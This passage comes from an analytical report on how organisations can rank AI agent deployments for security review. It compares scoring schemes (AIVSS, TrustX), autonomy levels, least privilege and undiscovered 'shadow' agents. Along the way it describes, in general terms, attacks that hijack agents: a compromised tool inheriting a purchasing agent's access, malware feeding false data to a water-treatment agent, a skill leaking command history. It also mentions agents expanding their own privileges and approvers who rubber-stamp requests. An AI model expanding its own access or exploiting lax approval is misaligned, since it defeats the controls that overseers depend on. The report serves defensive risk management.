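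Dutta and Moharir checked the scoring against a second formula with different weights. The two sets of scores had a rank correlation of 0.73, but gave the same label to only 6 of the 13 agents (46%). With so few agents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.9. The labels probably disagree partly because the formulas put their boundaries in different places. An organisation that attached mandatory controls to the labels would treat more than half of these agents differently depending on which formula it chose. Using the order of the scores is safer, and Dutta and Moharir recommend the score for triage, not for certification.

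None of these tests compares the scores with real harm. Dutta and Moharir ran no attacks and used no incident records. Both formulas use the same kind of declared information, so they could agree and both be wrong. Dutta and Moharir also scored published software rather than deployments, so AutoGPT gets the same score of 71, the highest, whether it is an isolated test copy or connected to a company's payroll.

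### When permissions change

The joint guidance describes a purchasing agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. The organisation checks the agent's permissions only at launch, and other agents gradually begin to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. The logs look normal because every action comes from a trusted agent.

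A deployment's access can grow even if nobody changes its configuration. The GitHub token has the same access as its user, so if the user joins a project with 20 private repositories, the assistant can reach those too. Agents can also extend their own reach. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes agents that install software, start tool servers and schedule scripts, all with the rights of the person running them.

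The agencies recommend logging every change to an agent's identity or privileges, auditing these regularly, and checking permissions at each request instead of only at startup. They would also bar agents from changing their own privileges. The log could also help with triage. If a helpdesk agent gains the power to reset passwords, the organisation can recalculate the agent's score that day and move it up the queue instead of waiting for an annual review.

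### Agents that nobody registered

An unregistered agent gets no score, so a ranking leaves it out. In the survey mentioned earlier, 82% of enterprises had found unknown agents, which shows that the problem is common but not how many agents are missing. A company counted toward the 82% if it had found even one agent or workflow that its security or IT staff hadn't known about (Cloud Security Alliance, *The Shadow AI Agent Problem in Enterprise Environments*, 2026). Token Security commissioned the survey, which had 418 responses, and 41% of respondents had made such a discovery more than once (Salivio, *Unknown AI agents plague 82% of enterprises, survey finds*, 2026). Yet 68% had said they had good visibility of their agents.

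Surveys of employees suggest a larger problem. Microsoft reports that 29% of employees said they used unsanctioned agents for work. Measurements from machines are probably better evidence, since they don't depend on what people know or admit. Canale and Soulis cite a vendor's study of nearly 10,000 developer environments, in which about half the developers had at least one MCP server installed. Some of these servers were missing from the central inventory. The same vendor estimates that security teams see about a third of their organisation's AI use. Both companies sell security products, so their figures should be treated with caution, especially the vendor's estimate of how much AI use security teams see.

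If the register lists only about a third of deployed agents, and unlisted agents are as risky as listed ones, then even a perfect ranking and enough time to review every listed agent would cover only about a third of the deployments that will cause harm. The share could be even lower, because nobody has checked the unlisted agents' permissions and they may be riskier.

Deployed agents are hard to find. An agent may be a short script with no installer, and it can behave like ordinary software that connects to a server and runs commands. Canale and Soulis built a detector for Windows computers that checks both a program's behaviour and whether it communicates with a known AI service. They tested it on 12 artificial agents and a set of ordinary programs, some designed to behave just like agents. Two simple rules based on behaviour alone flagged all of these lookalikes. The detector flagged none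 of them and found each agent in most of its runs.

The detector was less reliable with an agent that ran only occasionally, finding it in about one scan in three. That may be tolerable because the detector scans every hour. If the scans were independent, eight of them would find such an agent 96% of the time. Repeated scans help less with agents that are very short-lived or that reach a model through an undeclared relay. The test was also small and used a single workstation.

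The joint guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, recommends a trusted registry of agents. It advises organisations to tie each agent's identity to an approved role, regularly compare the registry with the agents that are running, and deny access to any agent or cryptographic key that isn't listed. *AI Trust OS* (2026) describes software that could do part of the comparison. The software reads monitoring data, creates an entry for any system missing from the registry, and prompts an administrator to assign an owner and a risk tier.

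This works for agents that send monitoring data or have their own identity. An agent that someone runs on a laptop with their own password may do neither, and its activity will look like an authorised employee's in the systems it connects to. Blocking unknown keys will therefore stop some unregistered agents, but probably not the home-made ones that are hardest to find.

### Cutting permissions instead of ranking them

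Removing excessive access could be a better response than ranking agents by it. Under the principle of least privilege, every agent gets only the permissions it needs for its task. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues that this is more practical for agents than for people, because an agent's task arrives as text, so software can work out the permissions when it assigns the task. Withholding a credential prevents an agent from misusing it, however capable the agent is, whereas a review helps only if the reviewer finds the problem.

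There is some evidence that cutting access works. *SkillScope* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 68,312 agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code, and found that 6,590, nearly 10%, did more than some of the tasks required. One skill for tracking work sessions also sent its reports to an outside recipient on Telegram and collected the user's command history. Restricting such actions cut the number that ran in tests by 89%, and the skills still completed every legitimate task the researchers tried. If software can do this automatically, *c*, the hours spent per deployment, is close to zero, and no ranking of reviews could avert as much harm per hour.

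It is hard to know what access an agent needs. Wu and colleagues stress that the same action can be proper for one request and excessive for another. The GitHub assistant needs only two read-only tools to summarise issues, but its next job might be to fix a broken program, which requires write access. Removing permissions with no logged use would take away those that are needed only rarely. It would also keep some that were never needed, because agents often pick a more powerful tool than the job requires. In research that Parkinson and colleagues cite, 6 of 11 agents did so in more than 30% of cases.

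An agent can instead start with few permissions and ask for more, but users must then judge each request. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. Most of those requests may well have been reasonable, but the figure is consistent with the World Economic Forum's warning about routine approvals. The available controls can also be too coarse. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) describes IronClaw, an agent system with just four permissions for its tools.

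Organisations can apply some access cuts, such as expiring credentials or a ban on deleting backups, to every agent without ranking them. Other cuts require someone who understands the workflow, and those people are often the ones who carry out reviews. Even after all the cuts, the purchasing agent must still be able to pay suppliers, and an email assistant must still read strangers' messages and send replies. Least privilege shortens the review queue, but it doesn't remove deployments whose jobs require dangerous access.

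## Autonomy and capability

Two deployments with the same access can carry very different risks, partly because their agents differ in autonomy and capability. Autonomy is how far an agent acts without a person approving or steering its steps. Capability is what the agent is able to do, whether or not its permissions allow it. The organisation that installs an agent sets its autonomy, while capability depends mostly on the model and its tools.

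### One model deployed twice

Suppose a company installs the purchasing agent from the first section in two offices, with the same model, tools, permissions and suppliers. In one office, a clerk approves every step before the agent takes it. In the other, the agent works alone, and someone checks the accounts at the end of the month. A capability test would give the same result for both. But the clerk in the first office can stop a wrong payment before it is made, whereas in the second office it may go unnoticed for weeks.

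*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. It also distinguishes autonomy from agency, which depends on an agent's tools and is close to access. For example, an agent that can only use a calculator might run all day without supervision but can hardly harm anyone, so high autonomy alone isn't enough reason to review a deployment first.

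### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues define five levels by the role that the user plays.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and decides, and the agent helps on request | Full control throughout |
| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks | Edit the agent's work or take it over |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and works, and asks for advice | Pause the agent and request changes |
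| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone unless it gets stuck, needs a credential or reaches a consequential action | Approve or reject |
| 5 | Observer | The agent makes every decision | Read the logs or use an emergency off switch |

When the clerk approves every step, the agent is hard to place on this scale, because the scale combines who plans the work with who authorises it. The agent plans the whole purchase, which suggests level 3 or 4, but it can't act without permission, which is typical of level 1. For triage, authorisation matters more, because a bad plan does no harm until the agent carries it out. A register of agents should probably list which actions need approval as well as the level.

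The user in this framework can also be another AI agent, so a level 4 deployment may have no person approving anything. For this reason, the register should name the approver too.

Requiring a human approver, which moves an agent from level 5 to level 4, may not reduce the risk much. Feng and colleagues consider the risks similar for an agent that can earn money on its own and one that can do so once a user gives a simple approval.

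One proposed test measures autonomy with a helper standing by. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone, then with approvals, then with advice, and so on until its success rate passes a threshold. An agent that passes alone is rated level 5. This seems to measure capability rather than autonomy. A purchasing agent would get the same level in two offices even if a clerk approved every step in only one of them, and a better model could raise that level without any change in the clerk's role. For ranking deployments, it is better to determine each one's level from its settings and logs.

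### Reading autonomy from the code

Reviewers can find some of those settings in the source code without running the agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Measuring AI agent autonomy* on ten applications built with AutoGen, an open-source framework for agents. AutoGen's setting for human input has three values. With "always", the agent asks a person for input after every step. With "terminate", it continues until someone tells it to stop, and with "never", it doesn't wait for anyone.

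Three researchers scored each application on this and four other attributes. The table shows the counts of their consensus results and how well they agreed before reaching consensus, measured by kappa (0 is chance agreement and 1 is full agreement).

| Attribute | Low autonomy | Middle | High autonomy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions the agent can take | 0 | 2 | 8 | 0.30 |
| Environment it runs in | 1 | 2 | 7 | 0.60 |
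| Orchestration (fixed sequence or open-ended) | 2 | 5 | 3 | 0.67 |
| Human involvement | 2 | 1 | 7 | 0.65 |
| Observability (dashboards, logs or neither) | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.47 |

Raters agreed on actions more often than the low kappa suggests. When eight of ten applications belong in one class, raters often agree by chance, and kappa discounts chance agreement. If the raters' individual answers were distributed like the consensus ratings, any two raters agreed about 78% of the time on actions and 84% on human involvement.

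The lack of separation between applications is a bigger problem for triage. Five of the ten got the highest level on all three of actions, environment and human involvement. In addition, actions and environment measure access, so an organisation that scored access separately would count it twice.

Human involvement can be hard to judge even when reviewers can read the code. Cihon and colleagues describe two applications, Dream Team and GraphRAG, as having one sub-agent that consults a person and others that do the work without one. Yet the consensus put Dream Team at the highest level of autonomy for human involvement and GraphRAG at the lowest. They also ask whether an agent that needs approval after each mouse click is less autonomous than one that needs it only after trying several search tools, and suggest the answer may depend on which actions need approval.

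Some of the ten are platforms for building agents. Their code shows the range of autonomy available, but not how much a particular deployment uses. Still, inspecting code takes little enough effort to repeat across a whole fleet, and is a reasonable way to find agents that someone has set to "never".

### What agents do in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people run agents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sampled 998,481 tool calls from customers' software in late 2025 and early 2026. A tool call is a single action, such as running a program or sending a message. Claude read each call in context, estimated whether a person was involved and whether the action was reversible, and rated risk and autonomy from 1 to 10.

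About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. About 8,000 calls, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible.

Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as an upper bound. Its researchers checked Claude's judgments by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it judged that nobody was involved, but it sometimes found human involvement where there was none. However, some customers may have people check the results later, which Anthropic can't see.

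These are shares of calls, and the shares of deployments could be very different. Suppose ten coding agents make 992 reversible calls each, and ten email agents send eight messages each, which can't be unsent. Only 80 of the 10,000 calls, or 0.8%, are irreversible, but half of the deployments do something irreversible.

To compare risk with autonomy, the researchers grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the ratings in each. Most clusters had low risk, while autonomy varied widely. Few clusters were high on both. The table lists some of the extreme clusters.

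| Cluster of tool calls | Risk | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building disguised back doors that steal access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Running routine system health checks | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Ranking by autonomy alone would put health checks and meeting reminders ahead of patients' records. These clusters are extremes, so we can't use them to estimate how closely risk and autonomy correlate overall, but they show that neither is a safe substitute for the other.

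The risk ratings are one model's judgement of its own actions, and Anthropic advises using them only for comparison. Many of the riskiest clusters were probably security tests. The study also left out clusters with too few customers or calls, so it may have missed the rare, dangerous deployments that a reviewer would most want to find.

A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows.

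### Whether approval counts as supervision

Anthropic reports that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approve 93% of the agent's permission requests. We can't tell from the approval rate alone whether those users are supervising. Suppose the purchasing agent makes 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and two clerks each refuse 70, so both approve 93%. One clerk reads every request and refuses 18 of the harmful ones, along with 52 harmless ones that looked odd. The other refuses at random. As in the first section, the agent's expected harm is $100,000 a year without an approval step.

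| | Approval rate | Harmful requests refused, of 20 | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful clerk | 93% | 18 | $10,000 |
| Clerk who refuses at random | 93% | 1.4 on average | $93,000 |
| No approval step | Not applicable | 0 | $100,000 |

A clerk who reads each request before approving it and one who doesn't would look the same in a register, but only the first makes much difference to the risk. An organisation could find out which kind it has by putting harmful requests into a test copy of the workflow and counting how many its staff approve. The approval log may also help, since someone who has approved thousands of requests within two seconds each probably isn't reading them.

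Even a careful approver can miss an attack made up of ordinary steps, such as the GitHub attack described earlier. A person who saw the agent's requests one at a time might reasonably approve each of them.

As with access, the autonomy users can give an agent matters more than the level its owner declared. Claude Code asks for approval of every action by default, but users can switch to full automatic approval. Anthropic found that people with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. A register entry based on the default would be wrong for many of those sessions.

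Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic's more favourable explanation is that people move from approving single actions to monitoring the work, and it argues against rules that require approval of every action. It sells the agent, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the argument is plausible because someone who follows a whole task may notice a problem that someone clicking through single steps would miss.

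The recorded reasons for interrupting are weaker evidence of safety. The most common, at 32%, was to give the agent missing technical context or corrections, and 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Programmers can also test code before releasing it, whereas interrupting an agent can't reverse a payment it has already made. A score could reasonably give credit for active monitoring when actions are reversible. For irreversible actions, it should give credit only when approval is required and there is some evidence that the approver refuses bad requests.

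### How researchers measure capability

Benchmarks, the fixed sets of questions or tasks that researchers use to compare models, stop being informative as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI gives the example of MMLU, a general knowledge test on which GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, GPT-4 86.4% in 2023 and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't honestly score much above 93%.

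Another measure is the length of the tasks a model can complete. METR, a research group that tests AI models, times human experts on each task and then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. Following the description in Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve can be written as follows, where *t* is the human's time and *a* and *b* are fitted for each model:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* − *b* × ln *t*)))

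The 50% time horizon is the value of *t* at which this probability is one half, or e^(*a*/*b*). A model with a five-hour horizon fails half of the tasks that take an expert five hours. If *b* were 0.7, for example, it would also fail about one in six half-hour tasks.

How much capability a given proportional increase in time horizon represents depends on the starting point. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 2-minute tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. A risk score that added a point for each tenfold increase would weight the two equally.

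The strongest models are becoming too capable for existing tests to measure. METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that capabilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

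Dangerous-capability tests cover particular kinds of harm. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes one in which novices try to carry out a simulated sequence of steps from a biological attack, some with access to a model and some without. The difference between the two groups' success rates measures the model's contribution. This helps a developer decide whether to release a model, but it is little help in predicting whether an internal helpdesk agent will reset the wrong password.

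A high score on a capabilities index doesn't guarantee good work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees, not even the two at the top of its capabilities index.

### Fewer mistakes and larger harm

A more capable model should make fewer mistakes on a given task, which lowers *p*, the probability of harm. But people may also give it more work and harder tasks. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 tasks a year and makes a damaging mistake in one of them. Its replacement makes one in every 4,000 tasks, so its owner gives it 5,000 tasks a year. Expected mistakes rise from 1 to 1.25 a year.

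Supervision may also fall as results improve. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Intervening less may well be sensible, since a more successful agent needs fewer corrections, but it also gives people fewer chances to notice a problem.

Capability can raise *H*, the size of the harm, because a strong model can do more with the same access. The agents in the print-server campaign, for example, could write their own exploits. If an attacker hijacks an internal agent that can run code, a strong model may find a way into other systems where a weak one might fail. A stronger model can therefore make a deployment safer against blunders but more dangerous when hijacked, and a single capability score can't represent both effects.

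Some kinds of mistakes persist as agents become more capable. Claude Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model METR had tested could solve, but it still occasionally misread nuanced instructions. An agent like this could misunderstand an instruction and competently carry out the wrong task.

### Training compute as a stand-in

Because capability is hard to test, some rules instead use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point for regulation when it supported a California law on AI safety.

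*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10²⁶ operations in training. A forum post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), notes that this figure includes the training that follows the initial stage on text. A reply to the post points out that the company's strongest models could still have used more, since the claim is only about "most" models.

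Another Anthropic co-founder, Sam McCandlish, attributed much of the recent improvement to better algorithms, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). He warned that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations alone could miss capable models, and said that Anthropic had been proposing 10²⁵ since June. Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability by two-thirds, a model that would have needed 2 × 10²⁶ operations can be matched by one that needs about 7 × 10²⁵, which is below the 10²⁶ threshold.

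Kaplan discusses another measure, pretraining loss, which reflects how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It doesn't reflect the effects of reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve problems, so it misses much of what makes an agent useful or dangerous.

An organisation cannot use compute to rank its own agents when they run on the same model, because they all have the same figure. Developers also usually keep that figure secret for competitive reasons, as IT之家 notes.

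### One model across the fleet

A measure of the model alone, such as a capability score, helps to rank deployments only when they use different models. If 1,000 deployments run on one model, adding its capability score to each deployment's risk score, or multiplying by it, doesn't change their order. Deployments that share a model may still differ in how much of its ability they can use. An agent that can run code can use more of it than one that fills in a form, but a good record of each agent's access already covers that difference.

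Upgrading a model that every deployment uses changes all their scores at once. Suppose an organisation rates each deployment's access, autonomy and capability from 0 to 10, adds the ratings, and reviews every deployment with a total of 20 or more. It has 50 such deployments and another 120 with totals of 18 or 19. If a new model raises every capability rating from 6 to 8, the review list grows from 50 to 170. If reviewers have time for only 50, they will choose the same 50, because the order hasn't changed.

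Upgrading to a better model increases risk more for some agents than for others. It makes little difference to an agent that can only summarise meeting notes for one team, but it could make a large difference to an agent with broad credentials that the old model wasn't skilled enough to misuse. A score that simply adds capability to access rises by the same amount for both agents.

An upgrade can also reduce the human attention that each piece of an agent's work receives. In a pilot experiment described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants one of two Claude models and asked them to make a program run faster. With the newer model, Fable 5, people needed about 4.4 hours of active work to match what others achieved in eight hours with Opus 4.6. If they use the time saved to take on more work, each hour of their attention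 has to cover nearly twice as much of the agent's output.

After a model upgrade, autonomy may take longer to change than capability. Anthropic found that the longest 0.1% of turns in Claude Code grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and that the growth was smooth across model releases. Reviewers should therefore update capability scores on the day of the upgrade and check autonomy again some months later, once people are used to the new model.

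Reviewing every agent again after each upgrade is rarely possible. Feng and colleagues propose certificates that state the highest level of autonomy an agent is allowed and that would lapse when its model or tools changed. Renewal could be faster after minor updates, but version numbers are a poor guide to which updates are minor. For example, METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 "a substantial step above" Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results.

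Testing the new model once for the whole organisation is more practical. Reviewers can then concentrate on deployments where the old model's limitations were the main protection. The coding assistant with a token for 50 repositories would be a good place to start, especially if its user approves everything.

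## Combining the factors into a ranking

After rating each agent's access, autonomy and exposure to outsiders, reviewers need a rule for turning the ratings into a ranking. They can add the ratings, take the highest one, multiply them, or follow a decision tree. Most published schemes for scoring agents use one of the first three rules or a mixture of them. The choice of rule can change which agents rank first, even when the ratings are the same.

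### Six agents and two reviews

Suppose an organisation has six agents that all run on the same model, but has time to review only two of them. Someone rates each agent from 1 to 5 on access (how much damage its permissions allow), autonomy and exposure.

| Agent | What it does | Access | Autonomy | Exposure | Sum | Highest | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade agent | Updates internal servers and can delete anything on them, without approval | 5 | 5 | 1 | 11 | 5 | 25 |
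| Website agent | Answers the public's questions from published pages | 1 | 5 | 5 | 11 | 5 | 25 |
| Payments agent | Pays outside suppliers after a clerk approves each payment | 5 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 5 | 20 |
| Email assistant | Reads a manager's mail and answers routine messages | 3 | 3 | 4 | 10 | 4 | 36 |
| Coding assistant | Changes the company's code on GitHub and asks before some steps | 4 | 3 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 36 |
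| Notes agent | Summarises internal meetings | 2 | 3 | 1 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

Adding the ratings selects the upgrade agent and the website agent. The website agent can hardly hurt anyone, but its high autonomy and exposure make up for its lack of access. Multiplying selects the email and coding assistants. The upgrade agent falls to joint third because no outsider can reach it, although it could still delete a service by mistake, as the Amazon agent did. Using each agent's highest rating leaves three agents tied for two places.

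A simple decision tree could select an agent for immediate review if its access allows serious damage (a rating of 4 or 5) and it can do any of that damage without approval (an autonomy rating of 3 or more). The upgrade agent and the coding assistant meet both conditions. The payments agent waits because a clerk approves its payments, and the other three agents get routine checks.

To compare the rules, we need to invent the actual values that the ratings represent. The last column below is *p* × *H* × *r*, the harm that a review prevents.

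| Agent | Probability of harm in a year (*p*) | Size of the harm (*H*) | Chance that review fixes the cause (*r*) | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade agent | 4% | $2,000,000 | 60% | $48,000 |
| Coding assistant | 10% | $500,000 | 80% | $40,000 |
| Email assistant | 20% | $150,000 | 50% | $15,000 |
| Payments agent | 3% | $1,000,000 | 40% | $12,000 |
| Website agent | 30% | $10,000 | 50% | $1,500 |
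| Notes agent | 5% | $5,000 | 80% | $200 |

| Rule | Agents reviewed | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | Upgrade, website | $49,500 |
| Highest rating | Two of upgrade, website and payments | $13,500 to $60,000, average $41,000 |
| Product | Email, coding | $55,000 |
| Decision tree | Upgrade, coding | $88,000 |
| Random choice | Any two | $38,900 on average |

The tree does best here only because of the invented numbers. If the upgrade agent's probability of harm were 1% instead of 4%, with the same ratings, the tree would avert $52,000 and the product rule would do best, at $55,000. An organisation that has never measured how often its internal agents fail on their own can't tell which case it is in.

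A mixed rule would follow *p* × *H* more closely. It makes sense to add autonomy and exposure, because they are partly separate routes to failure, and then multiply by access, because access limits the damage. This rule selects the upgrade agent (30) and the payments agent (25), and averts $60,000. The coding assistant ranks next, at 24.

The ratings are also ordered categories, so arithmetic on them has the same weakness as the old CVSS formula. Suppose the organisation relabels the five steps as 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16. The order of the agents on each factor stays the same, but the products become 256 for the upgrade and website agents and 128 for the payments agent and the two assistants. The product rule now selects the same two agents as the sum did. Relabelling doesn't affect the tree or the highest-rating rule, as long as every factor gets the same new labels, but those two rules produce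 more ties.

### AIVSS and the severity of known flaws

OWASP, a foundation that publishes free security guidance, has developed AIVSS, a scoring system for flaws in AI agents. Its project lead announced version 0.8 in March 2026 (Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*). In mid-2026, the security company Spektion described it as early-stage and still at version 0.8.

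AIVSS starts with a flaw's CVSS version 4.0 base score and adds an uplift based on the kind of agent that has the flaw. The assessor scores the agent on ten factors, giving 0 if a characteristic is absent, 0.5 if limited and 1 if fully present. In one of OWASP's examples, malware on a maintenance laptop feeds false data to an agent that runs a city's water treatment, and the agent shuts off the water supply.

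| Factor | What the assessor considers | Water agent |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether it acts without a person's approval | 1.0 |
| Tools | How broad and powerful its tools are | 1.0 |
| Language | Whether ordinary language drives its actions | 0.5 |
| Context | Whether signals from its surroundings drive its decisions | 1.0 |
| Non-determinism | Whether the same input can lead to different outcomes | 0.5 |
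| Opacity | How hard it is to trace why it acted | 1.0 |
| Persistence | How long it keeps memory | 0.5 |
| Identity | Whether it can switch roles or accounts while running | 0 |
| Multi-agent | How far it works with other agents or services | 1.0 |
| Self-modification | Whether it can change its own instructions, tools or code | 1.0 |
| **Factor sum** | | **7.5** |

The uplift closes part of the gap between the base score and 10:

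uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (factor sum / 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS score = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if a working demonstration exists, and 0.5 if the flaw is only theoretical. OWASP makes 0.97 the default, reasoning that many attacks on agents are written in plain language, so a demonstration is almost the same as a real attack.

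The water agent's flaw has a base score of 6.9. The uplift is 3.1 × 0.75 × 0.97, or 2.26, which brings the total to 9.16. Without effective mitigation, the final score is 9.2, which is Critical. The base score looks low for an attack that cuts off a city's water. OWASP's assessors recorded no impact on any system beyond the agent itself, although OWASP's guidance is to count every system the agent can reach.

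The mitigation factor changes the result far more than any of the ten agent factors.

| Mitigation | Factor | Water agent's score | Band | Highest score any flaw can get |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or weak | 1.00 | 9.2 | Critical | 10.0 |
| Partial | 0.83 | 7.6 | High | 8.3 |
| Strong | 0.67 | 6.1 | Medium | 6.7 |

A flaw with strong mitigation can't rate above Medium, and one with partial mitigation can't rate Critical, however severe it is and whatever the agent can do. If the water agent needed a person's approval for every action, its factor sum would fall by 1 and its score by only 0.3. If the assessor also rated the approval step as strong mitigation, the score would fall by another 2.9. This gives owners a strong incentive to overstate their controls.

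OWASP partly guards against this. It assumes no mitigation by default, and a strong rating requires controls that have been tested and work reliably in practice. It also calls the 0.67 provisional, because the designers chose it by consensus, and plans to adjust it as organisations report how well their mitigations work.

OWASP works through ten examples, all without mitigation. The base scores run from 2.1 to 9.4, and the final scores from 7.1 to 10.0.

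| Band | Examples by CVSS base score | Examples by AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|
| Critical (9.0 to 10) | 3 | 7 |
| High (7.0 to 8.9) | 3 | 3 |
| Medium (4.0 to 6.9) | 3 | 0 |
| Low (0.1 to 3.9) | 1 | 0 |

The examples illustrate what OWASP considers the core risks of agents, so scores for ordinary flaws might vary more. But the formula itself narrows the differences between scores. With a factor sum of 7.5 and the default multiplier, a one-point difference in base score changes the final score by about 0.27 points, and every flaw rates at least High.

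OWASP advises treating scores in the same band as equal, because the decimals don't reflect real differences in risk. Following this advice would leave seven of the ten flaws tied for first place. OWASP also states that the uplift can substantially reorder flaws compared with CVSS, but in its examples the uplift reverses only one pair, and both flaws end up Critical. The reordering would be larger among flaws in very different agents, such as a severe flaw in a simple agent and a minor one in a powerful agent.

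A more basic problem for triage is that AIVSS scores only flaws that someone has already found. None of the six agents above has a known flaw, so none has a score. AIVSS also has no formula for combining several flaws in one deployment, and OWASP warns against averaging. If a team gave each deployment the score of its worst known flaw, the deployments that testers had examined most would tend to rank highest.

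The factor scores reflect the attack as well as the deployment. In an example about a compromised software library, the agent gets 0 for language because the attack is in code, although the factor is meant to record how the agent takes instructions. In an example about a deepfake used to extort a chief executive, several scores describe the attacker's tool. The same agent could therefore have different factor sums for different flaws.

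AIVSS is more useful after a review has found something. It raises the score from 2.1 to 7.1 for a chatbot flaw that lets an attacker gradually shift the chatbot's goals. OWASP points out that the risk comes mainly from how the agent is set up, rather than from the flaw itself. In such cases, it recommends limiting the agent's memory, tools or autonomy, because a patch alone would barely change the risk. OWASP is also helping to develop an SSVC decision tree for agents, for use alongside the scores.

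### TrustX and the crowded top tier

*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) rates the agent itself Low (1), Medium (2) or High (3) on twelve dimensions: autonomy, decision scope, temporal coupling (how far actions chain together), action authority, system reach, blast radius, persistence, reversibility, control over other agents, data sensitivity, aggregation risk and data egress paths. An agent goes in the top tier if it rates High on any dimension or is at the highest of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels.

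Liu and colleagues argue that "no amount of low-risk properties should offset a single high-risk property". For example, a tool that helps doctors or bankers make decisions has a low-looking average of 1.42, which would hide its High rating for data sensitivity, given because it handles regulated data. They accept that the rule may seem too strict for useful but risky products, but argue that early warnings give developers time to add safeguards.

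That is a reasonable way to decide which controls an agent needs. Top-tier agents get measures such as outside validation and continuous monitoring, and an agent with one serious weakness may well need them. As a way to decide which agents to review first, the rule has a crowding problem. If each dimension were High for 10% of agents, independently of the others, the share of agents in the top tier would be

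1 − 0.9¹² = 72%

An organisation with 1,000 agents would have about 720 of them in the top tier. To keep the tier to 10% of agents, each dimension would have to be High for less than 1% of them. The true share would be lower than 72% because real ratings aren't independent. An agent that can act widely, for example, can often access sensitive data too. In the extreme case, where the same 100 agents rated High on every dimension, the tier would hold only those 100. However, a group of agents that work together takes the tier of its riskiest member, which moves more agents into the top tier.

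Liu and colleagues applied the scheme to typical examples of seven kinds of agent. Four were rated in the top tier, three in the middle and none at the bottom. Even a coding tool that only suggests the next few words rated Medium. The agent for payments and purchases also rated Medium, because they scored its authority to act as 1, the level for read-only or advisory agents. Their own table gives a 3 to agents with full authority to execute transactions, and that score would have made it the fifth agent in the top tier.

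The scheme would probably put every agent in our fleet of six except the notes agent in the top tier. The upgrade agent is fully autonomous, the website agent faces the public, the payments agent and the coding assistant use outside systems, and the email assistant can send data out. The organisation would still have to choose which two of the five to review first.

The twelve ratings already contain enough information to break these ties. The scheme totals and averages them, but the average never affects the tier. An agent is Low only if every rating is 1, and any rating of 2 or 3 puts it higher. A team could keep the tiers for assigning controls and use the totals to order reviews within a tier. Among the four top-tier examples, the order would be the autonomous agent (28), the tool-using agent (25), the physical agent (23) and the decision-support tool (17). A team could also order agents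 by their number of High ratings. If each rating independently had a 10% chance of being High, only 11% of agents would have three or more. Both methods would bring back the compensation that Liu and colleagues wanted to avoid, but only among agents that had already received the strictest controls.

### Averages, products and cut-offs

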